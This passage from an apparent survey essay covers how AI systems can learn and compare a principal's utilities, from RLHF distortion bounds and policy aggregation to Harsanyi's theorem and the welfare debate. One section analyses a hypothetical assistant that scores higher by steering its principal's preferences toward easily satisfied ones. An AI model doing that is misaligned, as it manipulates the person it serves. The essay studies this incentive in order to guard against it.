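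They also mention the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection is especially strong when the utility functions are guesses about one principal's preferences, because the credences already show how well the evidence supports each guess. If one guess implies that a mistake would injure her and the other that it would annoy her, giving them equal influence ignores how much worse the injury would be, which is the reason for caution.

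The alternative is to look for a unit that the guesses already share. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) gives the example of Inti, who is deciding whether to eat a fish. If animal suffering hardly matters, she values eating it at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she values eating it at −6 but still values avoiding it at −1, because going without lunch is equally frustrating in both cases. With a credence of 1/2 in each, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid it. Under all six rules in the table, the options would tie, because the rules make the gaps of 2 and 5 equal.

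Aboodi argues that the comparison is legitimate because Inti constructs both hypotheses herself and keeps one unit in mind throughout. If someone instead takes one function from W. D. Ross and another from Peter Singer, nothing suggests that the two philosophers used the same unit.

An assistant's guesses about its principal's utilities share a unit by assumption if they all come from one model of noisy choice with a fixed noise scale. If they come from separately trained reward models, their units may differ.

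We can also tie the unit to something outside the disputed options. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post proposed giving one dollar the same value in every function, so that option c no longer affects the choice between a and b. Suppose the principal would pay $10 to get a instead of b if u is right, and $30 to get b instead of a if v is right. Then a scores 0.52 × 10 = 5.2 and b scores 0.48 × 30 = 14.4, so the assistant should choose b. If she would pay only $5 to get b, it scores 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 and the assistant should choose a.

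Using the dollar as the common unit works badly if the hypotheses differ on how much the principal values money. If v implies that she hardly cares about money, she might pay $1,000 for b even if b mattered little to her, and v would then dominate the decision. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources.

The proposal has another problem when the functions' goals share a budget. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a function's goals adds less utility than the one before. The less we spend on those goals, the more utility the next dollar adds, so fixing that dollar's value at 1 shrinks the function's weight, and we spend even less. The commenter therefore gave up on using the proposal for moral uncertainty, but still thought it sensible for learning a person's values.

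This method counts a stronger preference for b as a real change if the utility of a dollar has stayed the same, but as a change of scale if the utility of a dollar has risen in the same proportion.

### Ranking policies instead of adding utilities

The case for an equal say is stronger with several principals, because a system can treat people unfairly. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers people who share an environment but have different reward functions. If we added up the rewards, doubling one person's numbers could change the chosen policy, even though that person would still rank the policies the same way. The paper therefore scores a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less than that policy. These scores depend only on rankings, so nobody has to compare units.

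The system can then choose the policy with the highest total score, or the one with the highest minimum score. There is always a policy that scores at least 1/e (about 37%) for everyone, however much they disagree.

In one experiment, a simulated inspector could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for accidents were on randomly chosen scales. The experiment measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. Adding up the rewards gave an index of 0.44, and maximising the lowest score gave 0.02.

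The apparent win depends on the index, which uses each person's results after setting that person's range to 1 and so assumes that the differences in scale mean nothing. If the people with large penalties really had more to lose, it would have been right to favour them, as the sum did. Policy aggregation cannot reflect this, because it treats a uniformly stronger preference as only a difference in scale.

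It also has the problem of duplicates. Suppose the only actions are A, which Ann wants, and B, which Bob wants. A policy of choosing between them by a fair coin toss beats half of all policies for each person. If we list A twice, more of the possible policies favour A, so the coin toss beats 75% of all policies for Bob but only 25% for Ann.

### What pooled comparisons can guarantee

Many economists would rather maximise people's average utility, which a theorem of John Harsanyi's is often thought to justify. But as the discussion of response times showed, pooled comparisons can favour a response with a lower average utility, even a much lower one. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer one response by 1, and the other 30% prefer a second response by a much larger amount. If that amount is 100, the second response is better by 29.3 on average, but the first still wins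 51% of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response drawn at random. The learned rewards can therefore change when the data include more paraphrases of the same answer.

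How much average utility can this lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Let k be the largest gap in utility that any user can have, in units of the noise scale. If each user answers only one comparison, then even with unlimited users, no method can guarantee a distortion below

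(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

When k is 5, a user with the largest possible utility gap between two responses picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. To see why, suppose there are many possible responses, and about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no one can tell from the data which response is special, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

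*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound exactly. It uses no reward model and searches for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If training doesn't limit how far the language model can move from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 when k is 5. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

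The next table adapts the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, with k = 5.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating Z | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve Z, but the original language model almost never produces Z and the limit on distance from that model keeps training from changing this. The choice is then between X and Y. RLHF gives Y the higher reward because Y does slightly better against Z, although X's average utility is more than six times as high as Y's. Nash learning compares X with Y directly and chooses X, which wins 71% of the time.

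These guarantees depend on Gölz and colleagues' assumptions that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same noise scale. Distortion is a ratio, so it has no meaning without a fixed zero point.

The assumption lets a user's utilities span less than the full range from 0 to 1. For example, a user who cares little may have utilities between 0 and 0.1. If one user's preferences are uniformly stronger than another's, the model counts that difference as real, up to the cap. It connects strength to data through a noise scale shared by all users, so it treats a user who is merely more decisive than another as caring more.

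### The sign estimator

To make the average easier to learn, Aouad and colleagues also assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around it. Of two responses, the one that wins most comparisons then also has the higher average utility. Their *sign estimator* fits the utility function whose ranking agrees with as many individual votes as possible. Standard training also rewards the function for predicting the size of each majority, which gives less weight to people with strong preferences.

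A test of the method used "digital twins", simulated people modelled on real users, without making their preferences symmetrical. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. This is a useful improvement, but 41° is still a large angle.

The sign estimator is meant to rank responses by average utility, so in principle a person's stronger preferences count for more. But a vote gives little information about how strong a preference is, and the method relies on the symmetry assumption to make up for this. In the example where 30% of users have a much stronger preference than the other 70%, utilities aren't symmetrical, and the sign estimator picks the wrong response, as standard training does. Doubling the strength of everyone's preferences doesn't change the ranking by average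 utility, so under this method it is only a change of scale.

### Averaging people's weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 26 members of academic communities each answered about 40 questions comparing the overall results of allocation systems. The study scored these results on six objectives, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It made each participant's six weights add up to 1, then averaged each weight across participants. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.04 for the distance hearts travel.

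Making the weights add up to 1 is a form of range normalisation. For every participant, moving from the worst score on all six objectives to the best is worth 1. Someone who cares a lot about transplants therefore has the same influence as someone who hardly cares, because normalisation treats a uniformly stronger preference as only a difference of scale. That seems reasonable if the participants are citizens giving a view on public policy. It would be harder to defend if they were patients with different amounts at stake.

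The paper also uses a second normalisation, in which the squares of the weights add up to 1, and treats the two as equivalent. They are equivalent for one person but can give different averages across people. Suppose Ann cares only about the first of two objectives and Bob cares about both equally. If the weights add up to 1, Ann's are (1, 0), Bob's are (0.5, 0.5), and the average is (0.75, 0.25). If the squares add up to 1, Bob's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the average is proportional to (0.71, 0.29). A gain of 0.1 on the first objective then makes up for a loss of 0.3 on the second if the weights add up to 1, but only 0.24 if their squares do.

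The range chosen for each objective also affects the weights. If the scale for distance covered twice as many miles, the weight on distance would double before normalisation. People who care about distance would then have less influence over the other objectives.

These choices hardly affect the study's main finding. The researchers trained a policy to maximise the average utility function and compared it with the current US system in a simulation based on historical data. The new policy did better on five of the six objectives, raising life-years gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1. It did worse on distance, which participants cared about least.

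The choice matters more when comparing against a policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years. That policy gained slightly more life-years per donor (10.2) but gave transplants to fewer disadvantaged patients. Which policy is better depends on the weights, and so partly on how the researchers put 26 people's preferences on one scale.

### A principal who changes

The same problem arises when a principal's preferences change over time. Her choices today and her choices next year reveal two utility functions, but not how to convert the units of one into the units of the other. The system may also be able to influence which function she ends up with.

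Suppose an assistant recommends how its principal should spend ten evenings. She now values an evening at the piano at 1 and an evening of videos at 0. After two evenings of videos, she would value videos at 3 and the piano at 0.

| How the assistant counts | Ten evenings of piano | Ten evenings of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Her utility on each evening, as it stands | 10 | 24 |
| The same, with her range set to 1 on each evening | 10 | 8 |
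| Her present utility throughout | 10 | 0 |

The first method treats her stronger preference for videos as real, and so rewards the assistant for creating it. The second treats the extra strength as a difference of scale, which removes that incentive. But the assistant could still gain by replacing a preference that is hard to satisfy with one that is easy. For example, if only half of her piano evenings went well and the rest were worth 0, the piano would score 5 and videos would still score 8.

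Using her present utility throughout avoids comparing the two functions, but it would also count against changes she might welcome, such as learning to enjoy an instrument she now finds dull. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

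## Does a learned utility measure the principal's welfare?

When the assistant in the last example turned its principal towards videos, her ten evenings scored 24 instead of 10. To call this a gain in welfare is to assume that the numbers measure how well her life is going. They might measure any of three things:

- **What she would choose.** Utility then only summarises her choices, including her choices among lotteries.
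- **How strongly she prefers it.** A larger gap means that she wants the better option more.
- **How well off it makes her.** A larger gap means that her life goes better by a larger amount.

Someone may always choose a cigarette over an early night, and crave it intensely, even though the early night would do her more good. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames much of the confusion on the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for numbers that represent her preferences. The main dispute about how the two are related concerns a theorem by John Harsanyi that people often cite to support maximising average utility.

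### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem, from 1955, has three premises. The first is that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The second is that the overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are from everyone's point of view together, also satisfies them. The third is that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person, and that one lottery is better overall than another if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of people's expected utilities, once we choose the right unit for each person.

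Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss gives them either an apple and a strawberry or a coconut each. In another, it gives either Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, or Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same even chance of their favourite fruit in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for Ann, equally good for Bob, and therefore equally good overall. If we set the value of two coconuts at 0, then

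½ × value(apple and strawberry) = ½ × value(apple only) + ½ × value(strawberry only).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of satisfying both people is the sum of the values of satisfying each.

Harsanyi believed that his theorem justified utilitarianism. But utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's welfare, and the theorem is about the sum of their utilities.

### Twenty-five pounds for certain

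Amartya Sen objected that nothing in the theorem connects the size of a utility gap with the size of a welfare gap. Suppose someone is indifferent between 25 pounds for certain and an even chance of 100 pounds, with nothing otherwise. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 pounds has a utility of 1, then 25 pounds has a utility of 1/2. At least two explanations fit:

- **Diminishing benefit.** The first 25 pounds do her as much good as the next 75. Her welfare gain from 25 pounds is half her gain from 100, and she is neutral about risks to her welfare.
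- **Dislike of risk.** Every pound does her the same amount of good, so she gains a quarter as much from 25 pounds as from 100. The gamble offers twice as much welfare on average, but she would give up the difference to avoid the risk.

If she dislikes risk in this way, her utility is the square root of her welfare, since √(1/4) = 1/2. The truth could also lie between the two explanations. Her choices among lotteries can't show which is right, because both explanations give her the same utilities. Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes. Arrow wrote that we could square the von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers and say that the person maximises the expected square root of the result. He thought that treating the original numbers as welfare would make the division of society's income depend on people's taste for gambling.

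A case with two people shows how much depends on the explanation. Suppose Ann and Bob both have these preferences, and we can either give them 25 pounds each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100. Both are indifferent, so by Harsanyi's premises the two options are equally good overall. If it doesn't matter which of them gets the money, the coin toss is as good as giving 100 pounds to Ann. So giving them 25 pounds each is as good as giving 100 pounds to one of them.

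| Explanation of their preferences | Total welfare from 25 pounds each | Total welfare from 100 pounds for one | What it means to rank the two equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing benefit | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 | Only the total matters, as utilitarians believe |
| Dislike of risk | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1 | An equal share makes up for a smaller total, as prioritarians believe |

The theorem therefore links how bad inequality is to how bad risk is, but it supports utilitarianism only if people are neutral about risks to their welfare.

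In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish two objections to the theorem. Sen objects that it contains no independent notion of individual welfare to add up. John Weymark argued in 1991 that the adding itself is optional, because the axioms concern only the order of a person's preferences among lotteries. We may therefore replace her utilities with their squares, and the overall ranking is then no longer a sum of the new numbers. On Weymark's view, we use the original numbers because they are convenient.

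Harsanyi replied that a person's utilities show the "subjective importance" of her various goals. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", namely wanting to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Broome finds the reply weak, because von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility by its role in choices under risk, and importance in those choices need not be importance for ethics. Even if Harsanyi were right, he would have shown only that utility measures how strongly people prefer things, and would still need to show that whatever matters more to a person does her more good.

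### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The gap between learned utility and welfare would close if a lottery were exactly as good for a person as the average welfare it offers, weighted by probability. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed it in 1738. Bernoulli saw that a guaranteed 100 dollars may be better than an even chance of 200, because extra money does less good the more one has. But he did not allow that a guaranteed amount of *welfare* may also be better than a gamble with the same average.

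Broome admits that the hypothesis looks implausible. If the goodness of someone's day depends on the hours she spends thinking about philosophy, the hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than a coin toss between two hours and none. He begins his defence by asking what it means for one amount of welfare to be larger than another. A plausible answer is that the larger amount counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. The person with the 25 pounds finds that a chance of rising to 100 balances an equal chance of falling to nothing. On that answer, the two gaps in welfare are equal, so the welfare of having 25 pounds is halfway between that of having nothing and that of having 100.

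On its own this is a weak argument, as Broome says, because the risk may itself be bad and may be what decides the comparison. Harsanyi's theorem makes it stronger. In the case of Ann and Bob, who start with 25 pounds each, Ann's gain of 75 pounds exactly makes up for Bob's loss of 25, although nobody faces any risk. The same utilities determine how gains and losses count within one life and between two. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that they measure welfare, and that anyone who disagrees needs to propose another measure.

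Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that if Harsanyi's premises hold, and it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, then one attitude to risks to welfare must be correct for everyone. Risk neutrality then seems the least arbitrary attitude. But a critic could take this result as a reason to doubt the premises, since it seems incredible that the same attitude to risk is right for everyone.

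In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) is not persuaded by attempts to defend Harsanyi with measurement theory. He concedes that one of them, from Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had overlooked, but denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat utility as cardinal. He argues that another of Broome's proposals uses comparisons of preference strength, which the axioms don't supply.

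Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen from his own starting point, a classical utilitarian who already has an independent measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They prove that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that obeys the axioms and respects everyone's preferences among lotteries, then each person's welfare must be a positive affine transformation of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

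Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob each gained only a quarter as much from 25 pounds as from 100. The utilitarian would then rather give 100 pounds to either one of them than 25 pounds to each, and so would prefer the coin toss. But Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two, so the utilitarian could not respect their preferences. Either 25 pounds is worth half as much to them as 100, or one of the assumptions must be rejected. The proof will not convince a determined critic, because a utilitarian who thinks that Ann and Bob are simply cautious may well overrule their caution.

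In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) sides with the critic, arguing that utility combines a person's welfare with her attitude to risks to her welfare. He proposes a different measure of welfare that still relies only on ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's own comparisons of their welfare. With this measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also objects that Harsanyi implicitly makes society neutral about risks to welfare even when its members are not, and suggests that society should adopt their average attitude.

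### Does welfare have a scale of its own?

Sen's objection assumes that there is a fact about how large differences in welfare are, with which utilities might disagree. Greaves doubts this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Someone moving cubic packages into a storeroom might ask whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can see which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. The doorway must be 2, 1.41 or 1.26 times as wide, respectively, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which is meant.

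Greaves suggests that before decision theory, people used "well-being" too loosely for it to pick out one exact scale, though they could say which lives were better and even that 100 dollars does more good to someone very poor than to someone comfortable. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise rather than confusing utility with welfare. Physicists similarly made "mass" precise when relativity showed that the word could stand for either of two quantities.

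Sen thought he had access to an independent scale. In a dialogue he invented, a character who seems to speak for him says that his welfare numbers come from introspection. Greaves replies that introspection can't give a word a meaning it lacks. Someone who wonders whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, has not asked a real question, however sure he feels of the answer. Greaves also rejects the opposite extreme, that every term needs its own measuring procedure, because "force" and "mass" in Newton's physics would fail that test.

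There are other ways to give welfare a scale, and each requires some assumption. The table draws mainly on a list by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk.

| Basis of the scale | Two gaps in welfare are equal if ... | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | an even chance of gaining one balances an even chance of losing the other | Risk to welfare is neither good nor bad |
| Time | they are worth the same number of years in a good state | Welfare adds up over a life |
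| Numbers of people | helping equally many people across either gap is equally good | Welfare adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi hoped to prove |
| Noticeable steps | they contain the same number of barely noticeable increases in pleasure | Welfare is pleasure, and all such steps are equal |
| Brain activity | they match equal differences in, say, how fast certain neurons fire | Welfare is pleasure, and the same activity is always worth the same |
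| Ranking of changes | exchanging the worse outcome for the better is equally good in both cases | People can rank changes consistently |

If welfare is measured in noticeable steps, someone who notices smaller differences appears to gain more welfare from the same rise in income, because the rise covers more steps. Similarly, when a system learns utility from noisy comparisons, someone who chooses more consistently appears to care more.

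Greaves argues that lotteries have an advantage over physical measures. The number of brain states between two levels of happiness may be unrelated to how much the difference matters, whereas a ranking of lotteries already reflects which outcomes are worth risking for which others. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either meant the lottery scale all along or was indeterminate between that scale and others. If so, the extra mathematics in Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof would not help, because their independent measure of welfare would have no definite meaning either.

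This clears Harsanyi of a blunder, but nobody who adopts his definition can say, "100 pounds would do me four times as much good as 25, but I'd rather not risk it." Most people would think that sentence makes sense and is sometimes true. The last method in the table gives it a meaning, because we could ask the speaker whether going from nothing to 25 pounds is as good for her as going from 25 to 100, or only a third as good. If people give stable answers to such questions, and those answers don't match the utilities inferred from their choices between lotteries, it becomes harder to maintain that only one scale is worth calling welfare.

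The positions differ on what a learned utility can tell us about the relative size of gaps in welfare.

| Position | Welfare from 25 pounds, as a share of the welfare from 100 | When do gaps in a learned utility match gaps in welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, and Broome's defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis | Half | When the utility correctly predicts her choices among lotteries |
| Sen and Weymark | Her choices don't say | Only if separate evidence about her welfare confirms it |
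| Greaves | Half, if we adopt Harsanyi's definition; otherwise perhaps no exact answer | When the utility correctly predicts her choices among lotteries, but as a matter of definition |
| Dietrich | Less than half if she dislikes risks to her welfare | Only after we remove the effect of her attitude to risk |

Even Harsanyi's view doesn't automatically apply to a utility that a system learned from comparisons between risk-free outcomes, since differences in that utility need not predict which lotteries the principal accepts.

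### When the order is wrong too

Every row of that table depends on the assumption that the principal prefers what is better for her. Broome and Greaves avoid this assumption by stating Harsanyi's theorem in terms of what is good for each person. A system that learns from someone's preferences has to make the assumption, which is sometimes false. When it is false, the learned utility may rank an outcome that is worse for her above one that is better, even if it represents her preferences perfectly.

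The principal may have mistaken beliefs. For example, she may prefer swimming to walking because she doesn't know about the strong current. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why wants and beliefs are hard to separate. How much she wants a refreshing swim with friends depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how much she minds cramp depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. To find a preference that no belief affects, we might have to ask her about complete descriptions of the world. This complicates the natural reply that we should respect her wants and correct her beliefs. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont for the related view that people are the authority on their tastes but not on the facts. Broome also shows that beliefs cause trouble for Harsanyi's theorem, because if people disagree about probabilities,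 no overall ranking can in general obey the axioms and also respect everyone's preferences among lotteries.

Even when a principal's beliefs are correct, her preferences may not track her own welfare, because she may prefer something for other people's sake. A woman who gives 100 pounds to famine relief instead of buying a coat may know all the facts and still end up colder and no happier. Her choice shows that she ranks the gift higher, but it makes her better off only if welfare consists in getting what one prefers, whatever the preference is about. Harsanyi gave a special role to what he called "ethical" preferences, which Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, describes as those a person would have if she showed sympathetic but impartial concern for everyone. A utility function that represents these preferences measures everyone's welfare together, not hers in particular.

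Adding up preferences about other people's lives can count one person's good several times. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 to Ann, and three friends each want it for her with a strength of 2. The total is 16, but it would be 10 for someone without friends who valued the promotion just as much. If Ann's friends would be delighted, some of the extra 6 may be real welfare. If they never hear about the promotion, it is hard to see how it makes them better off.

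Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. A woman might want to be a doctor but live where no medical school admits women. After some years as a cleaner, she no longer wants to study medicine and would turn down a place if offered one. Her preferences now fit her life more closely, but her life may be no better than before. Her present choices don't reveal the loss, and she may have no false beliefs to correct.

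Adaptation is not always a sign that something has gone wrong. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up the cello and come to love it more than she ever loved running. Preferences alone don't distinguish her case from the cleaner's. We would also need to know how the preferences formed and what each person can do and enjoy, and we would need a view about what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, a cleaner who has become content is better off than when she longed to be a doctor, but if it also includes knowledge and achievement, she may be worse off than she thinks.

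## Should the distinction between welfare gains and changes of unit decide which differences count?

We can apply three tests to a difference in a learned utility. It passes the *behaviour test* if it changes what the system does, the *data test* if the principal's preferences could reveal it, and the *welfare test* if it reflects a real change in how well off she is. Skalse and colleagues formalise the first two by asking how much ambiguity in the reward function a given use can tolerate, and how much of that ambiguity unlimited data would remove.

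The welfare test comes from work on ranking distributions of welfare among people, in which Sen, Morreau and Weymark, and Nebel separated real changes from changes of unit. They were not writing about utilities learned by an AI system, so we have to draw on both literatures to build the case for and against applying the test there.

Some work on AI borrows from Sen's framework. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) studies reward functions that rank outcomes for a whole society. It requires the ranking to stay the same when all citizens' utilities are scaled by the same factor, and proves that only reward functions that agree with utilitarianism satisfy this condition and three others. The condition refers only to the utility numbers, so it covers a real doubling of everyone's welfare as well as a change of unit, which is the feature Sen questioned. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run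 a Government?* (2024) classifies utilities by how far we can measure them and compare them between people, since this determines which measures of social welfare a system can use.

### Six changes

The table applies the three tests to a principal whose utilities for A, B and C are (0, 1, 4). The system learned these utilities from noisy comparisons, with the noise scale set to 1.

| Change | Does it change what the system does? | Could preference data reveal it? | Is it a real change in her welfare? |
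|---|---|---|---|
| New unit: (0, 2, 8) | Not if someone converts the costs and thresholds too | No | No |
| Every stake really doubles: (0, 2, 8) | Only if the system weighs her utility against something fixed | Only if we know that the noise scale stayed the same | Yes |
| Added constant: (10, 11, 14) | Only if the system uses a threshold for a level of utility, or gets the constant at every step of a task that can end | No | Not if only the zero has moved |
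| New spacing, same order: (0, 3, 4) | Yes, when it faces risks or trade-offs | Yes, from choices between lotteries | Yes, if gaps in utility match gaps in welfare |
| Potential shaping | It keeps the same ranking of policies, but training may go differently | Only from comparisons of parts of a run | No |
| Less erratic chooser, recorded as (0, 2, 8) | Only if the system weighs her utility against something fixed | Her choices change, but doubled stakes would change them in the same way | No |

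A smaller unit, doubled stakes and a less erratic chooser all give the system the numbers (0, 2, 8). Sen noticed that the first two look alike. The third looks the same because noisy choices don't show whether the chooser has stronger preferences or chooses more consistently. Only the welfare test distinguishes doubled stakes from the other two.

Adding 10 to every utility is also ambiguous. It may only move the zero of the scale, or it may mean that every outcome has become better for the principal by 10, as might happen if she recovered from a chronic illness. Her preferences among A, B and C are the same either way.

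### What the welfare test can do

A designer who relied on the other two tests could discard real changes by mistaking them for changes of scale. For example, a home-care assistant might relearn its principal's utilities every month and rescale them so that the best and worst outcomes differ by 1. In March, its worst mistake would spoil her afternoon. By April she is frail, and every mistake does her ten times as much harm. The ratios between the harms are unchanged, so the rescaled utilities are too, and the assistant checks its work no more carefully than before.

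Rescaling can still be the right choice, but it needs a reason. Nebel cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning that a rule can ignore information about welfare without implying that the information doesn't exist. Someone may think we can compare people's levels of welfare but that the comparisons are morally irrelevant. Similarly, a designer who rescales utilities may believe that their overall size means nothing, or may have decided that it shouldn't count. Whitfill and Slocum give the first kind of reason for dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which they call "without loss". A designer could do the same division so that richer annotators don't get more influence, but that would be a moral decision, which a theorem about units can't justify.

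The test also applies to amounts that a developer has set separately. As in the train-booking example, the developer should convert them when only the unit has changed, and leave them alone when the stakes have really doubled. The developer should also convert them if the principal has only become less erratic, because a system that fixes the noise scale at 1 measures her utility in units of her inconsistency.

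### Where the test falls short

To apply this rule, the developer has to know why the numbers doubled, and the principal's choices don't show it. Collecting several kinds of preference data doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity in a reward function if each source reveals something the other leaves open, but demonstrations, choices between lotteries, and comparisons with an unknown noise scale all leave the unit open.

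Evidence beyond the principal's preferences might help distinguish welfare gains from changes of unit. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses a possible target for AI in a person's interests, meaning what is objectively best for her. It concedes that we can't observe interests directly. But we can collect information about what makes lives go well and what people believe contributes to their well-being. Most people agree on some core elements of well-being even when they disagree about the theory. In the home-care example, a medical record would show that mistakes had become more dangerous.

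Nebel also describes experiments in which people match differences of one kind with differences of another, such as a difference in loudness between two sounds with a difference in brightness between two lights. A similar method might work for utility. If the principal matched the gap between A and B with a larger difference in brightness each month, that would be weak evidence that her stakes had grown, because her sense of brightness or her way of matching the two might have changed instead.

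A system that only maximises the principal's expected utility does not need evidence that separates welfare gains from changes of unit, because doubling every gap leaves the best option the same. The distinction matters only when the system weighs her welfare against something outside her utility function, such as the developer's money, a training penalty or another person's interests. Combining all of these into one utility function would still require comparing the welfare of different people, which is the problem Sen's distinction was meant to address.

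Some differences are neither gains in welfare nor changes of unit. Potential shaping, for example, changes the rewards for different steps by different amounts without making the principal better or worse off. It can still affect whether an agent steps into lava during training, so a designer who considered only welfare and units would overlook it.

A change in noise can also be neither a welfare gain nor a change of unit. Suppose the principal learns to judge B against C more carefully, which halves the noise in that comparison, but her choices between A and B stay as noisy as before. If the system sees only these two comparisons, it now records gaps of 1 and 6 instead of 1 and 3, so the utilities it assigns to A, B and C change from (0, 1, 4) to (0, 1, 7). No change of unit or zero turns one set into the other. Before, the system would give up B for a gamble between C and A only if the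 chance of C was above 25%, but now it would do so above about 14%. The change affects both her choices and the system's behaviour, so it passes the first two tests, yet acting on it would be a mistake.

The welfare test also assumes that the learned numbers measure welfare. The debate between Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark showed that this is doubtful even for a principal who satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* assumes that utility and welfare are closely linked. In its model, people choose between outcomes by introspecting on how satisfied they are, so their utilities are proxies for their welfare.

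Without that assumption, the test can require the developer to choose between theories of welfare. Suppose the principal comes to want everything twice as intensely. Nebel notes that on some theories, how good an outcome is for someone depends partly on how much she values it. On those theories, the principal's stakes may have doubled. If welfare is pleasure, they have doubled only if the outcomes also give her twice as much pleasure or pain.

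Some differences in utility should count even though they have nothing to do with the principal's welfare. If she comes to care more about famine relief, her utility for donating rises, but a donation may do her no more good than before. An assistant that ignored the change for that reason would serve her badly. The distinction between welfare gains and changes of unit is useful in a narrower case, when all the learned utilities grow or shrink together. A developer can then use it to decide what to find out before changing the costs, penalties and thresholds that the system compares with those utilities.

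### Could everything double without anything changing?

Even this narrower use assumes that a uniform doubling would be a real change. A dispute about physical quantities gives some reason to doubt that. *Absolutists* about mass believe that each object has its own mass, and that these masses explain why one object is twice as massive as another. *Comparativists* believe that relations such as "twice as massive as" are more basic, and that an object's mass in kilograms depends on those relations.

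Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, explains Shamik Dasgupta's 2013 argument for comparativism. We measure a mass by comparing it with a standard. If every mass, including the standard's, were twice as large, the comparisons would give the same results. We could even describe the doubled world with the old numbers by doubling the unit. Comparativists conclude that these are one world described in two ways, and that we can do without absolute masses. Baker (2014), in *Some Consequences of Physics for the Comparative Metaphysics of Quantity*, interprets this as the symmetry claim that some changes to the less basic facts leave the basic facts unchanged.

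Morreau and Weymark use the same arithmetic to support the opposite conclusion. In their example, everyone's welfare falls by half, and measuring it in a unit half the size restores the original numbers. They say the change of unit hides a real change. A comparativist about welfare would reply that if a change of unit can always cancel a uniform change in welfare, no real change occurred.

Absolutists answer that doubling every mass would have visible effects. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile escapes the Earth's gravity if launched from the surface at more than about 11.2 kilometres per second. If the Earth had twice the mass and the same size, the projectile would need about 15.8. At 13 kilometres per second, it would escape in our world but fall back in the doubled one, although the mass ratios are the same in both. *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses* develops an argument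 of this kind and concludes that absolute masses are detectable in a weak sense.

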